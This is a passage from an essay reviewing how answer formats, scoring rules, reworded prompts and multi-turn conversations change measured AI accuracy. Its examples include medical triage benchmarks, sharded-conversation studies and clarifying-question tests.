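The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of free-text answers overall, including some answers to the emergency vignettes, where disagreement mattered most. For the DKA vignette without blood results, in its original wording and answered in free text, one judge found an emergency recommendation in 1 of 6 answers and the other in 5 of 6. Across the four emergency vignettes in that format, the first judge's verdicts imply an under-triage rate of 46% and the second's a rate of 25%. The reported rate of 35.4% is the average of the two.

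A doctor who had not seen the judges' verdicts then audited a small sample that the team had weighted towards difficult answers. On the contested answers, the doctor always read the model's literal recommendation the same way as at least one judge. The doctor disagreed more seriously with the answer key, and the doctor's own view of the right level of care fell within the key's accepted range on fewer than half of those answers. The doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled responses as safe and did not agree that the asthma vignettes required D.

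This is the opinion of one doctor, who co-wrote the replication. The three doctors who set the levels in the original study were also its co-authors, but they worked independently of one another, consulted published guidelines and agreed closely. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and reduced peak flow point to impending respiratory failure. An outside panel could help settle the matter, which has a large effect on the under-triage rate. Without the asthma vignettes, ChatGPT Health's rate on the original emergencies would be 5 of 32, or 15.6%.

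Fraile Navarro and colleagues are careful not to claim that their comparison separates changes in a model's advice from differences in how the judges scored similar advice, since each format produced a new response. The letter formats also differed, because the original prompt asked for an explanation and the patient-style prompt forbade one. To isolate the scoring, a researcher could take a single written answer and compare the letter the judges assign to it with the letter the model gives as a summary of its advice. The evidence so far shows that measured accuracy depends on the format, but not how much of the difference comes from the advice.

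Fixed categories can still be the right choice. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) suggests that free-text answers are hard to evaluate for medical devices, and that models which assign a probability to each triage category may be easier to assess. The best of the 16 models in that study triaged 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly. A test with forced categories matches how people use a product that shows them only a category, but ChatGPT Health answers its users in prose.

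### Failures that the format does not explain

The original study and the replication tested different systems. ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, according to the original study's log, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product itself. On the symptoms-only asthma vignette, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in 1 of 16 variants, while GPT-5.2 did so in all 16 in the replication, with exactly the same prompt. The prompt alone cannot explain that gap, so some of it must come from the model, the way OpenAI set up the product, or both.

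The DKA failures are also hard to attribute to the forced choice of a letter. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the version with blood results in 5 of 16 responses. The prompt asked for an explanation before the letter, and in these five the explanations supported the letter. One identified early or mild DKA but cited the patient's alertness and ability to keep down sips of fluid as reassuring. Another warned that DKA can escalate but advised only that the patient get a medical evaluation soon. If the forced letter had hidden better advice, some of it should have appeared in the explanation, although a model told in advance that it must choose a letter may write its explanation to match. The six models in Study 2 recommended the emergency department for this vignette in every run and every format.

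ChatGPT Health seems to have made some real triage errors in January 2026, but 51.6% seems a poor estimate of how often it would make them in ordinary use. These studies don't show whether the true rate is higher or lower. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication. According to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, an announcement from their institution, Mount Sinai, they tested the system at a single point in time and plan to evaluate updated versions.

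Instructions can also improve a score. In another experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition was from how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest accuracy in the paper, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66.7%. The experiment used a single run per case. The instruction also required one of four fixed labels, so some of the benefit may have come from the answer format.

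### Reading the case and choosing the answer

Requiring a model to answer with a letter could affect its understanding of the case, or only its choice of answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of three small open-weight models, using the same 60 vignettes. Free text helped one model and seemed to hurt the others. With patient-style messages, Gemma 3 4B scored 55.0% when answering with a letter and 71.7% in free text, while Gemma 3 12B fell from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen3-8B fell by 6.7 points, which could easily be chance.

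The layout of the options caused some of the smallest model's errors. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which recommendation, its accuracy in answering by letter rose to 69.8%, nearly the same as in free text. Simple position bias does not explain this, because the model had no general preference for a particular letter. The original layout somehow pushed it towards "see a doctor in a few weeks" when the right answer was "within 24–48 hours".

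The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. Using activity from while the models were reading a case, the probes distinguished emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats. Some of this similarity was inevitable because the models process text from left to right and the instruction to choose a letter came after the case.

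The probes did worse at the point where the models began to answer, and for Qwen they did no better than chance. They lost about as much accuracy in free text as in the letter format, so this loss doesn't show that the letter format makes a model lose track of the emergency, and it cannot by itself explain why the formats gave different scores. The features, or recurring patterns of activity, that were strongest at that point are better evidence that the format affects the choice of answer. In the two Gemma models, these features were almost entirely different in the two formats, and most of those specific to the letter format responded to the answer instructions. However, altering features linked to the format in the smallest model changed at most 2 of its 60 answers, and the cause of the difference in scores remains unknown.

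### Prompt sensitivity and rigid scoring

Researchers knew long before the triage dispute that superficial changes to a prompt could change a model's score, an effect called prompt sensitivity. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that the results of GPT-3, a 2020 model, varied drastically with the phrasing of the prompt and the order of its examples. Sclar and colleagues (2023) and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) documented similar effects in later models and found that rewording a prompt could change which model scored higher.

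Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this came from the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates, which varied the instructions and the option labels but kept the task the same. For the multiple-choice questions, they first used a common method that takes the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without reading a written answer. They then let the models write their answers and had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

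On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the probability method. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points with that method and half a point with a language model as judge. Someone who saw only the probability-method scores might have concluded that Gemma 2 could do school science only when asked in the right way.

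The models' rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured how closely the rankings under different templates matched, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the four models they scored both ways on ARC-Challenge, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the expert-level questions of GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so better scoring solved only part of the problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the language-model judge did, so good scoring does not require a language model.

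People also checked a sample of answers. They judged the answers to be either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Random sampling cannot explain the changes between templates, because the models always chose the likeliest next token. An average can therefore stay almost constant while many individual answers switch between right and wrong, and failing a question under one template is only weak evidence that a model cannot answer it.

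Ordinary bugs in scoring programs can distort results. In their experiment with clinician-style instructions, Fraile Navarro and colleagues first used a program that could not handle markdown, the symbols that models often use to produce bold text and headings. Models that formatted their answers therefore appeared to over-triage until the team corrected the program. Without the correction, the team might have reported a difference in formatting as a difference in medical judgement.

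The models in *Flaw or Artifact?* were small or are now old, and results for stronger ones vary. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on questions from the US law school admission test with no special prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a constrained answer format. On 1,037 questions, no model showed a statistically significant difference among the three conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.6%, 97.8% and 98.2%. Scores this high leave little room for a better prompt to help, but a drop caused by a harmful prompt would still have been visible. On these questions, the strongest models seem robust to changes in instructions and answer format.

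*Brittlebench* (2026), by contrast, reports that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by roughly 2%. It also reports that scores varied enough between prompts to reorder leaderboards. The two findings are compatible because a typing error damages the question itself, whereas an instruction to act as an expert leaves it intact. A 2% loss also matters a great deal when ranking models that are one point apart, but very little when judging whether a model knows the material.

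The choice of scoring rule can matter far more. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored models on the same 615 questions by a standard rule and by a stricter one called Complete Answer scoring. Under the stricter rule, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 88.0% to 50.9%, and that of GPT-5.4 fell from 87.2% to 47.6%. GPT-5's lead over Gemini 3 Flash Preview grew from 3.3 points to 14.5. Both rules can be valid, because a student who wants help getting started on a problem and a company that needs a finished analysis would reasonably care about different scores.

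### Requests that take something false for granted

All these comparisons depend on the task staying the same when the wording changes. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* distinguishes this kind of prompt sensitivity from "specification fragility", where a model fails because the request leaves the task unclear or partly unstated. A clear request can also rest on a false assumption.

Suppose someone asks a model, "Which antibiotic will clear up my cold fastest?" The question presupposes that antibiotics cure colds, which is false because viruses cause colds. "What's the quickest antibiotic for getting rid of a cold?" changes only the wording, so it calls for the same correction. "Will an antibiotic clear up my cold?" is a different request because it asks whether antibiotics cure colds instead of presupposing that they do.

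A model might answer the third question correctly and still name a drug in reply to the first. This would differ from ordinary prompt sensitivity because the third question prompts the model to check the belief, while the first requires it to notice an error that nobody mentioned. Together, the answers would show that the model has the relevant medical knowledge but doesn't reliably use it to correct a user. As with the tables problem, whether that counts against its capability depends on what the tester set out to measure.

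If a question wrongly presupposes that an antibiotic is needed, the best reply says so, and an answer key that lists the name of an antibiotic will mark that reply wrong. If the prompt offers four antibiotics and requires one letter, the model cannot give the best reply, and the protocol is at fault. Before treating two requests as rewordings of each other, a tester can ask whether a well-informed person would give the same answer to both. If not, a difference in score may show only that the tasks were different.

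The remarks from family and friends in the triage study fall between these cases. They didn't change the medical facts, and so shouldn't have changed the right level of care, but they suggested a false conclusion from those facts. In vignettes with two acceptable levels, adding such a remark made the model depart from its usual recommendation more often, in 13.3% of responses instead of 3.3%. In the clearer vignettes, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect on under-triage.

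Other models may be more easily swayed by a reassuring remark. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original prompt for the DKA vignette without blood results, it recommended the emergency department in all 8 variants without such a remark and in only 1 of the 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. This was a single vignette with one response per variant, but a drop from 8 to 1 is hard to attribute to chance. Claude recognised the emergency in the same format when the remark was absent, so neither having to answer with a letter nor a lack of medical knowledge explains the failure. Patients do repeat what their relatives have told them, so an evaluator who removed the remark as a distraction would no longer be testing something that a health assistant has to deal with.

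## Tasks revealed over several turns

People often give a model the details of a task bit by bit, adding some only when they see what the first answer missed. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a model's score. They used sharded conversations, in which a task with a known answer is split into pieces, or shards, that a simulated user reveals turn by turn.

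### A snowball problem in five pieces

In one task, a boy named Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

In the sharded version, the user starts by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other shards add the fight with his sister, the rate of 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. If the melting comes last, a model that answers as soon as it has two numbers to divide will give three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

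GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, plays the user. It sees all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, picking the one that best fits the conversation. If the model under test asks how fast Jay works, the user should reveal his rate. The model under test isn't told that more details will follow. After each reply, the test software decides whether the model has attempted an answer or done something else, such as asking a question. The software extracts and scores any answer. The conversation ends when the model gets the right answer or the user runs out of shards.

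In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues point out that this arrangement favours the model in one respect. A model that makes five attempts during a conversation gets credit for its best one, while a model given the whole task at once gets only one attempt.

The researchers prepared 600 tasks of six kinds: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving math problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. They ran 15 models ten times on each task in each of three conditions, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every kind of task when the details came gradually. The average relative drop was 39%, so a model that scored 90% on complete requests would typically fall to about 55%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, fell further on database queries, from 97.3%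 to 43.8%.

### Ruling out lost information

Splitting a task into shards might lose information the model needs or make the wording worse. The three conditions separate these effects from the effect of the conversation. In FULL, the model receives the original request in one message. In CONCAT, it receives all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. In SHARDED, it receives them over several turns. Lost information or worse wording would lower scores in CONCAT as well as SHARDED, but CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94.9% of the database queries right in CONCAT, so nearly all of its drop in SHARDED came from receiving the shards separately.

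Some of this agreement comes from task selection, because the researchers discarded any task whose CONCAT score was less than 80% of its FULL score in preliminary runs. This filter is sensible for a control condition, but the 95.1% therefore applies to carefully checked shards, and people who break up their own requests may lose more. Rewording also lowered scores more for three of the smaller models, which kept only 86% to 92% of their FULL performance in CONCAT.

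When a task is spread over several turns, the facts arrive separately, and the model's earlier replies, including any wrong guesses, stay in the conversation. A further condition, RECAP, helps to separate these two effects by adding a last message in which the user restates every shard. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 90.9% in CONCAT, 59.1% in SHARDED and 76.6% in RECAP. The last message in RECAP contained everything the model received in CONCAT, so the remaining 14-point gap presumably comes from the conversation before that message. Replaying conversations with an edited history can test this more directly.

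The transcripts also suggest that early guesses lower scores. In code and math, the average score was 30.9% when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4% when it waited until the last fifth. Tasks on which models answer early may also be harder in other ways, so early answering may not explain the whole gap. But the models that answered early also had more attempts, which should have raised their scores. Correct programs written in sharded conversations were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from a complete request, perhaps because the models kept patching earlier attempts instead of starting again.

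The effect appears even in short conversations. Laban and colleagues divided each of 31 tasks into two to eight shards, and two were enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable. The effect seems to depend on whether a new shard changes the existing answer. Both models translated a German document about as well when they received two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones.

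### Aptitude and unreliability

An average drop of 39% doesn't show whether models now fail some tasks every time or most tasks some of the time. Pass@k and pass^k can separate these cases, but Laban and colleagues used other measures. They calculated three quantities for each task from the scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ of its $N = 10$ runs, where 0 is a failure and 100 a complete success:

$$\bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

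$\bar P$ is average performance. $A$, called aptitude, estimates how well the model does in its best runs. $U$, called unreliability, is the gap between its best and worst runs. Each quantity is then averaged over all the tasks.

Two models that each attempt ten tasks ten times could both average 60% but differ in aptitude and unreliability. One might always solve the same six tasks and never the other four, which gives it an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. The other might solve every task in 6 of its 10 runs, which gives it an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A developer would want to know which model they had, because the first may lack some skill that four of the tasks require, while the second can evidently solve them all.

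Between FULL and SHARDED, the 15 models' aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. In sharded conversations, good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that models get lost mainly because they become unreliable, with only a minor loss of aptitude.

That conclusion depends on a lenient definition of aptitude. When each run either succeeds or fails, a model needs only two successes in ten runs to get the full aptitude score of 100. Sorted from lowest to highest, its scores are eight zeros and two hundreds, and the usual rule for calculating percentiles places the 90th between the ninth and tenth scores, which are both 100. (With one success, the same rule gives an aptitude of 10.) If a model drops from ten successes to two, its aptitude therefore stays at 100 and the whole change counts as unreliability, even though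 the model now fails eight runs in ten.

Chance makes the measure more lenient still. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each run has an 85% chance of at least two successes in ten:

$$1 - 0.7^{10} - 10(0.3)(0.7^{9}) \approx 0.85.$$

The small loss of aptitude shows that models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time. This is good evidence that they were not completely unable to do the tasks, but occasional success is well short of the reliable success that Harding and Sharadin require for a capability.

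Reducing the randomness in how models choose their words did not make them reliable in sharded conversations. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete requests fell from 17.8 to 2.8, but in sharded conversations it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user also ran at zero. Models' replies can still vary at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

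### Newer models on the same tasks

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused 414 of these tasks in a benchmark called Intent-Eval and tested both small open-weight models and recent commercial ones. Average accuracy was 91.73% when the model received the whole task in one message and 55.43% when it received the task over several turns.

This is a relative loss of 40%, almost the same as the one that Laban and colleagues reported, but it doesn't follow that models have made no progress. Intent-Eval scores only the final response, so a model can't succeed on an earlier attempt. The average also conceals large differences between kinds of task, as these percentages for one message and for several turns show:

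| Model | Math | Code | Database | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 → 73 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 98 → 74 | 95 → 81 | 93 → 43 | 96 → 49 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97 → 70 | 92 → 76 | 93 → 42 | 98 → 40 |
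| Qwen3 8B | 92 → 64 | 73 → 41 | 86 → 38 | 97 → 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 → 34 | 45 → 25 | 79 → 22 | 93 → 56 |

Three of the commercial models lost almost no performance on coding tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have made models more robust in this kind of conversation.

The researchers also tested whether extra discussion lowers accuracy when it doesn't change the task. In one condition, the user asked two additional questions about a requirement, such as why the number of bags of onions mattered when calculating their cost. Average accuracy fell by a further 4.43 points. The published scores show a loss of about 12 points in code, 4 in actions, 2 in math and none in database queries. Most of the loss in code came from three models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which dropped from 99% to 68%, and Claude Sonnet 5, which dropped from 88% to 58%. GPT-5.6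 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed at 90% or above. Extra discussion does not seem to reduce accuracy in general, but it can lower a score that otherwise looks secure.

Proposals that the user withdrew lowered average accuracy more, to 47.37%. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and the question is how much more Jairus earns after 20 tasks each. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then rejected it. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. Adding a rejected proposal to a single complete message also lowered accuracy, by 7.52 points, so this kind of mistake doesn't require a conversation over several turns.

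### Does the test hold the scores down?

The table's database scores look odd. Seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43%, and five of them, from different developers or model families, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks. In the actions column, Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, although it was the weakest model in every other column. If these scores measured how well each model follows a conversation, better models should score higher.

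The protocol may be limiting the models. The simulated user has instructions to ignore anything the model calculates or guesses and never to confirm it. Only the model's final response counts, and the user's last message may contain just a minor detail. A model that responds to that detail without restating the whole query would fail even if it had understood everything. A researcher could investigate this by reading the final responses and checking whether different models fail the same tasks.

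A training experiment shows that the low scores are not a fixed ceiling. Chen and colleagues made two copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, stayed unchanged and received the complete task in one message. The other, the student, received the whole conversation and wrote a final answer. At each point in that answer, the researchers compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to every possible next token, and adjusted the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. In symbols, training reduced

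$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \text{JS}\!\left(p_t^{\text{student}},\, p_t^{\text{teacher}}\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

After training on 307 database tasks, Gemma 4 26B's score rose from 42% to 64% on the sharded database test and from 40% to 83% on actions. Across four models and all conversation types, average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, while training models to imitate the teacher's answers raised it to 47.4%. *MAIGO* (2026) describes a related method that removes the assistant's earlier replies from the conversation the teacher sees.

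The teacher is a copy of the same model, so it has no database skill that the student lacks. The student learned to do in conversation what it could already do with a complete request. By the standard in OpenAI's 2021 Codex paper, a model has an ability if a small amount of training elicits it, so Gemma had the capability before training. The result is less informative about why Gemma failed at first. The training conversations had the same format as the test, so Gemma may have become better at combining facts, or it may have learned what sort of final response scores well.

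*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) suggests that the design of the conversation makes a large difference. The study mostly used scripted user messages that preserved every number exactly. In one condition, the user simply revealed further details twice, and GPT 5.5 fell from 99% to 96% on problems from GSM8K. Intent-Eval's math tasks also came from GSM8K, and every model lost at least 18 points on them. The two studies used different models and different selections of problems, but the number of pieces each task was split into, the wording and the simulated user's behaviour probably explain part of such a large gap.

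GPT 5.5 also lost little in database queries, falling from 80% to 76%, and in software repair, falling from 86% to 80%. The tests were small, so these drops amount to four of 100 tasks and three of 50. But on research questions that required searching a collection of documents, it dropped from 65% to 46%. It scored 57% on the same questions in longer conversations where the user also corrected details and changed the task. Those conversations allowed more searches in total, which may have helped.

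Changing the task did more harm than adding to it. GPT 5.5 scored 87.5% on the math problems when the user twice moved from one question to a related one, and 80.5% when the conversation included two new details, two corrections and two changes of task. Evaluators measuring how well current models handle gradually revealed information therefore have to specify what else happens in the conversation.

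### Rewording mistaken for conversation

The CONCAT condition turned out to be especially important for systems that search a collection of documents before they answer, a technique that developers call retrieval-augmented generation. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, turned 750 questions into sharded conversations. Each question required facts from several documents. The researchers tested ten models with seven search methods and without any search, and scored answers by how closely their words matched the reference answer. They divided the loss into two parts:

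$$\bar P_{\text{FULL}} - \bar P_{\text{SHARDED}} = \underbrace{(\bar P_{\text{FULL}} - \bar P_{\text{CONCAT}})}_{\text{rewording}} + \underbrace{(\bar P_{\text{CONCAT}} - \bar P_{\text{SHARDED}})}_{\text{conversation}}.$$

When the search used all the user's messages so far, scores fell by an average of 5.1 points, or 11.7% of the FULL score. The effects of rewording and of the conversation varied greatly between search methods. With BM25, which matches keywords, rewording lowered the score by 11.7 points and the conversation raised it by 5.2. With HippoRAG, which first has a language model pick out the names in the question, rewording lowered the score by only 1.4 points, but the conversation lowered it by another 3.4. Averaged over the seven methods, the published figures imply that rewording lowered scores by about 5.8 points and the conversation raised them by about 0.6. A researcher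 who compared only FULL with SHARDED would have blamed the conversation for a loss that came from the wording.

But the conversation did lower scores somewhat, and this was partly hidden because each new turn triggered another search and gave the model another chance to answer. Handa and Azad found that even when both the complete question and the sharded conversation had retrieved all the supporting documents, the sharded version scored 11.6 points lower, so the models were failing to combine evidence they already had. Without any search, rewording accounted for 2.5 points of the loss and conversation for 1.5.

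### The argument that the interaction failed

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores fall in sharded conversations but deny that this reflects a lack of capability. They describe it as "a breakdown in interaction" between user and model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's success depends on working out what the user wants and then carrying it out.
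2. Its ability to carry out a given task stays about the same, however the user presents the task.
3. In conversation, users leave things out, so the messages don't contain enough information to determine what they want.
4. The model fills the gap by assuming what an average user would want. A larger model only becomes better at guessing what the average user wants.
5. Therefore the failure comes from a mismatch between user and model, and neither larger models nor better training can remove it alone. The model needs information about how this particular user communicates.

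They express the division between understanding and execution as a formula. Let $C_t$ be the conversation up to turn $t$, $I_t$ a possible intent of the user and $R$ the model's response. Then

$$P(R \mid C_t) = \sum_{I_t} \underbrace{P(R \mid I_t)}_{\text{execution}} \cdot \underbrace{P(I_t \mid C_t)}_{\text{inference}}.$$

Suppose a model correctly infers what the user wants in 60% of conversations, and solves 95% of tasks when it does. If it always fails when it infers incorrectly, it will succeed in $0.95 \times 0.60 = 57\%$ of conversations. A tester who sees only the 57% might conclude that the model is bad at the tasks, even though nearly all the failures happen because it inferred the wrong intent.

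The formula assumes that the conversation affects the response only through the intent the model infers, so once the model knows the intent, the rest of the conversation should make no difference. The RECAP results make this doubtful. The user's last message stated the whole task, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received the shards with no conversation before them. Tack and colleagues found something similar when they restated the user's full current request at every turn. On database queries in which the user had changed the task, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored without the conversation. The models may still have misread these restated requests, but if so, the user's wording was probably not the cause.

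The idea that intent inference causes much of the loss has better support. At the end of each turn, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, and a second model judged its answer. On math problems, GPT 5.1 identified the user's intent correctly 98% of the time when the user had revealed two details and 82% of the time when the user had changed the task twice. Its accuracy on the problems themselves was also lower in the second case, at 87% compared with 97%.

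The premise about missing information fails for the sharded test. In the early turns, any answer to "How long before Jay's ready?" has to be a guess, but by the last turn the user has revealed every shard, and the CONCAT results show that the shards are enough. In Liu and colleagues' own results, a memory system that retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, and they conclude that the model usually had the facts but could not determine how to apply them. That is a weakness in how the model reads a conversation, which a better model could overcome.

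Liu and colleagues misread Laban and colleagues' results when they argue that larger models don't help. They say that performance falls by a nearly constant 60% across models, but the reported average loss was 39%. The 15 models kept between 50.5% and 66.1% of their FULL performance, about 61% on average, so the 60% appears to be the share they kept. That share was still fairly similar across models, as the argument requires, but this could be because all the models faced the same tasks and the same simulated user, not because they share a picture of an average user. The recent models that keep almost all of their accuracy in code also don't fit the pattern.

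Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second language model, the mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the model under test. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's average score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7% on complete requests, but the four underlying scores average about 91.1%. On either figure, the mediator recovered a little over half of the loss.

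The remaining loss could come from the mediator misreading the user, though we can't tell from the final scores how often it did. The facts were available to it. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.9% with the mediator, but 84.4% on the same four kinds of task in Laban and colleagues' experiment, when it received all the shards as a list. Its scores on complete requests were almost identical in the two studies, at 86.9% and 86.8%. The mediator had the harder job because it worked from a conversation that also contained the assistant's mistaken guesses.

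The rules that helped the mediator don't seem to concern any particular user either. One is to collect the facts the user has given and ignore the assistant's speculation, which would be good advice for reading almost any conversation. Training also improved models in Intent-Eval without any information about a user's habits. Both results suggest the models lacked a general skill, even if knowledge of the individual user would help too.

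Liu and colleagues also changed the order of the shards, because they thought Laban and colleagues had shuffled them. (According to the conference version, the simulated user chooses each shard to suit the conversation.) Scores still fell sharply when the details came in a more logical order, so a confusing order is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

### A user who never objects

Liu and colleagues make a better argument when they observe that the simulated user doesn't correct wrong assumptions. If a model told a real person that Jay needed three hours, the person might reply, "No, you've forgotten that they melt." The simulated user just mentions the melting as one more fact. In ordinary conversation, someone who moves on from an answer without objecting has usually accepted it. The simulated user breaks this convention, so a model can reasonably mistake its lack of objection for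 approval.

This argument doesn't require any information to be missing, and it is strongest when no later shard contradicts the model's guess. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and the model writes one that also removes duplicates. The user doesn't comment on this and next asks for alphabetical order by surname. The user's silence is some evidence that removing duplicates is acceptable, but the program will fail the scoring tests. The model might not have added that step if it had received the same details in a single message, so much of the fault lies with the interaction.

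It works less well for the snowballs. Once the user has said that 2 melt every 15 minutes, three hours can't be right, whether or not the user has complained about it. The withdrawn pay rise is an even clearer case, because the user explicitly rejected the $0.90 that GPT-5.6 Luna then used. If capability means only the ability to carry out a fully stated task, neither mistake shows that the model lacks it. But both models would have had everything they needed to understand the user, so the models failed to infer what the user meant.

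The silent user also makes it hard to know how large the loss would be with real users. Laban and colleagues think their test probably understates it, because real users may give up in frustration or never mention a crucial fact. But real users can also object to a wrong answer as soon as they see it, which would reduce the loss.

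## Clarifying questions, corrections and other chances to repair a misunderstanding

An objection is one of several ways to repair a misunderstanding. Suppose Ana asks her colleague Ben to leave a report on Sam's desk. Ben asks, "Sam Lee or Sam Okafor?" and Ana says, "Lee." Ben noticed the problem and Ana fixed it. If Ben had gone straight to Okafor's desk, Ana might have said, "No, the other Sam," and so both noticed the problem and fixed it herself.

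In 1977, the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks called such moves repair and distinguished the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. They observed that speakers mostly correct their own words. A listener who spots a problem usually points to it, perhaps with "Who?" or "Huh?", and lets the speaker fix it. A chat assistant that asks a clarifying question starts a repair that the user completes, while a user who writes "No, I meant the other one" both starts and completes the repair.

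Repair is part of what the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called grounding in 1991, the process by which people in a conversation look for evidence that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. A nod is enough when the subject is a report, but a pharmacist who takes down a dose over the phone should read it back. Clark and Brennan also argued that people try to keep their joint effort low, and that the effort depends on the medium. For example, asking a question takes little effort face to face and much more by letter. An agent that stops halfway through a long job to ask a question and waits for a reply is closer to someone writing a letter than to someone talking face to face.

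### What changes when a test allows questions

In a test that bars questions, as the triage test did, a model can only guess at a missing fact. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" For 2023, the answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company or $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps division. The benchmark counts three plausible readings of the question. If users wanted each reading equally often, a model that had to give one answer without asking could be right, on average, only a third of the time, however well it understood company accounts.

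An answer key based on the most obvious reading hides this problem. When Wang and colleagues scored the same GPT-4o answers two ways, 37.0% matched the reading a non-expert would assume, but only 12.1% matched the one the user intended.

Allowing questions removes the ceiling that missing information puts on a model's score, but the model then has to notice that something is missing, choose to ask, ask a useful question and use the reply. A model that managed each step 80% of the time would get through all four in $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of conversations, and it could still make mistakes in the task itself.

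The gains from letting a model ask questions can still be large. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tool-use tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could all complete, and deleted one or two facts from the instructions. With two facts missing, Opus 4.5 completed 38.7% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and 80.6% when it had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 rose from 40.3% to 77.4%. The models could evidently do these tasks with full instructions, so most of the failures without the tool are poor evidence of inability. But the researchers chose half of the altered tasks because agents had always failed them without the missing facts, so the size of the gain doesn't show how much questions would help with ordinary requests.

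Letting agents ask clarifying questions can also lower their scores. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with the original instructions, with deliberately faulty instructions, and with the same faulty instructions plus permission to ask. On operating-system and database tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 84.8% with the original instructions. Faults in task details, such as a missing value, reduced this to 46.3%, and permission to ask raised it to 68.7%. But on tasks that relied on outside software services, permission to ask lowered agents' scores, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous.

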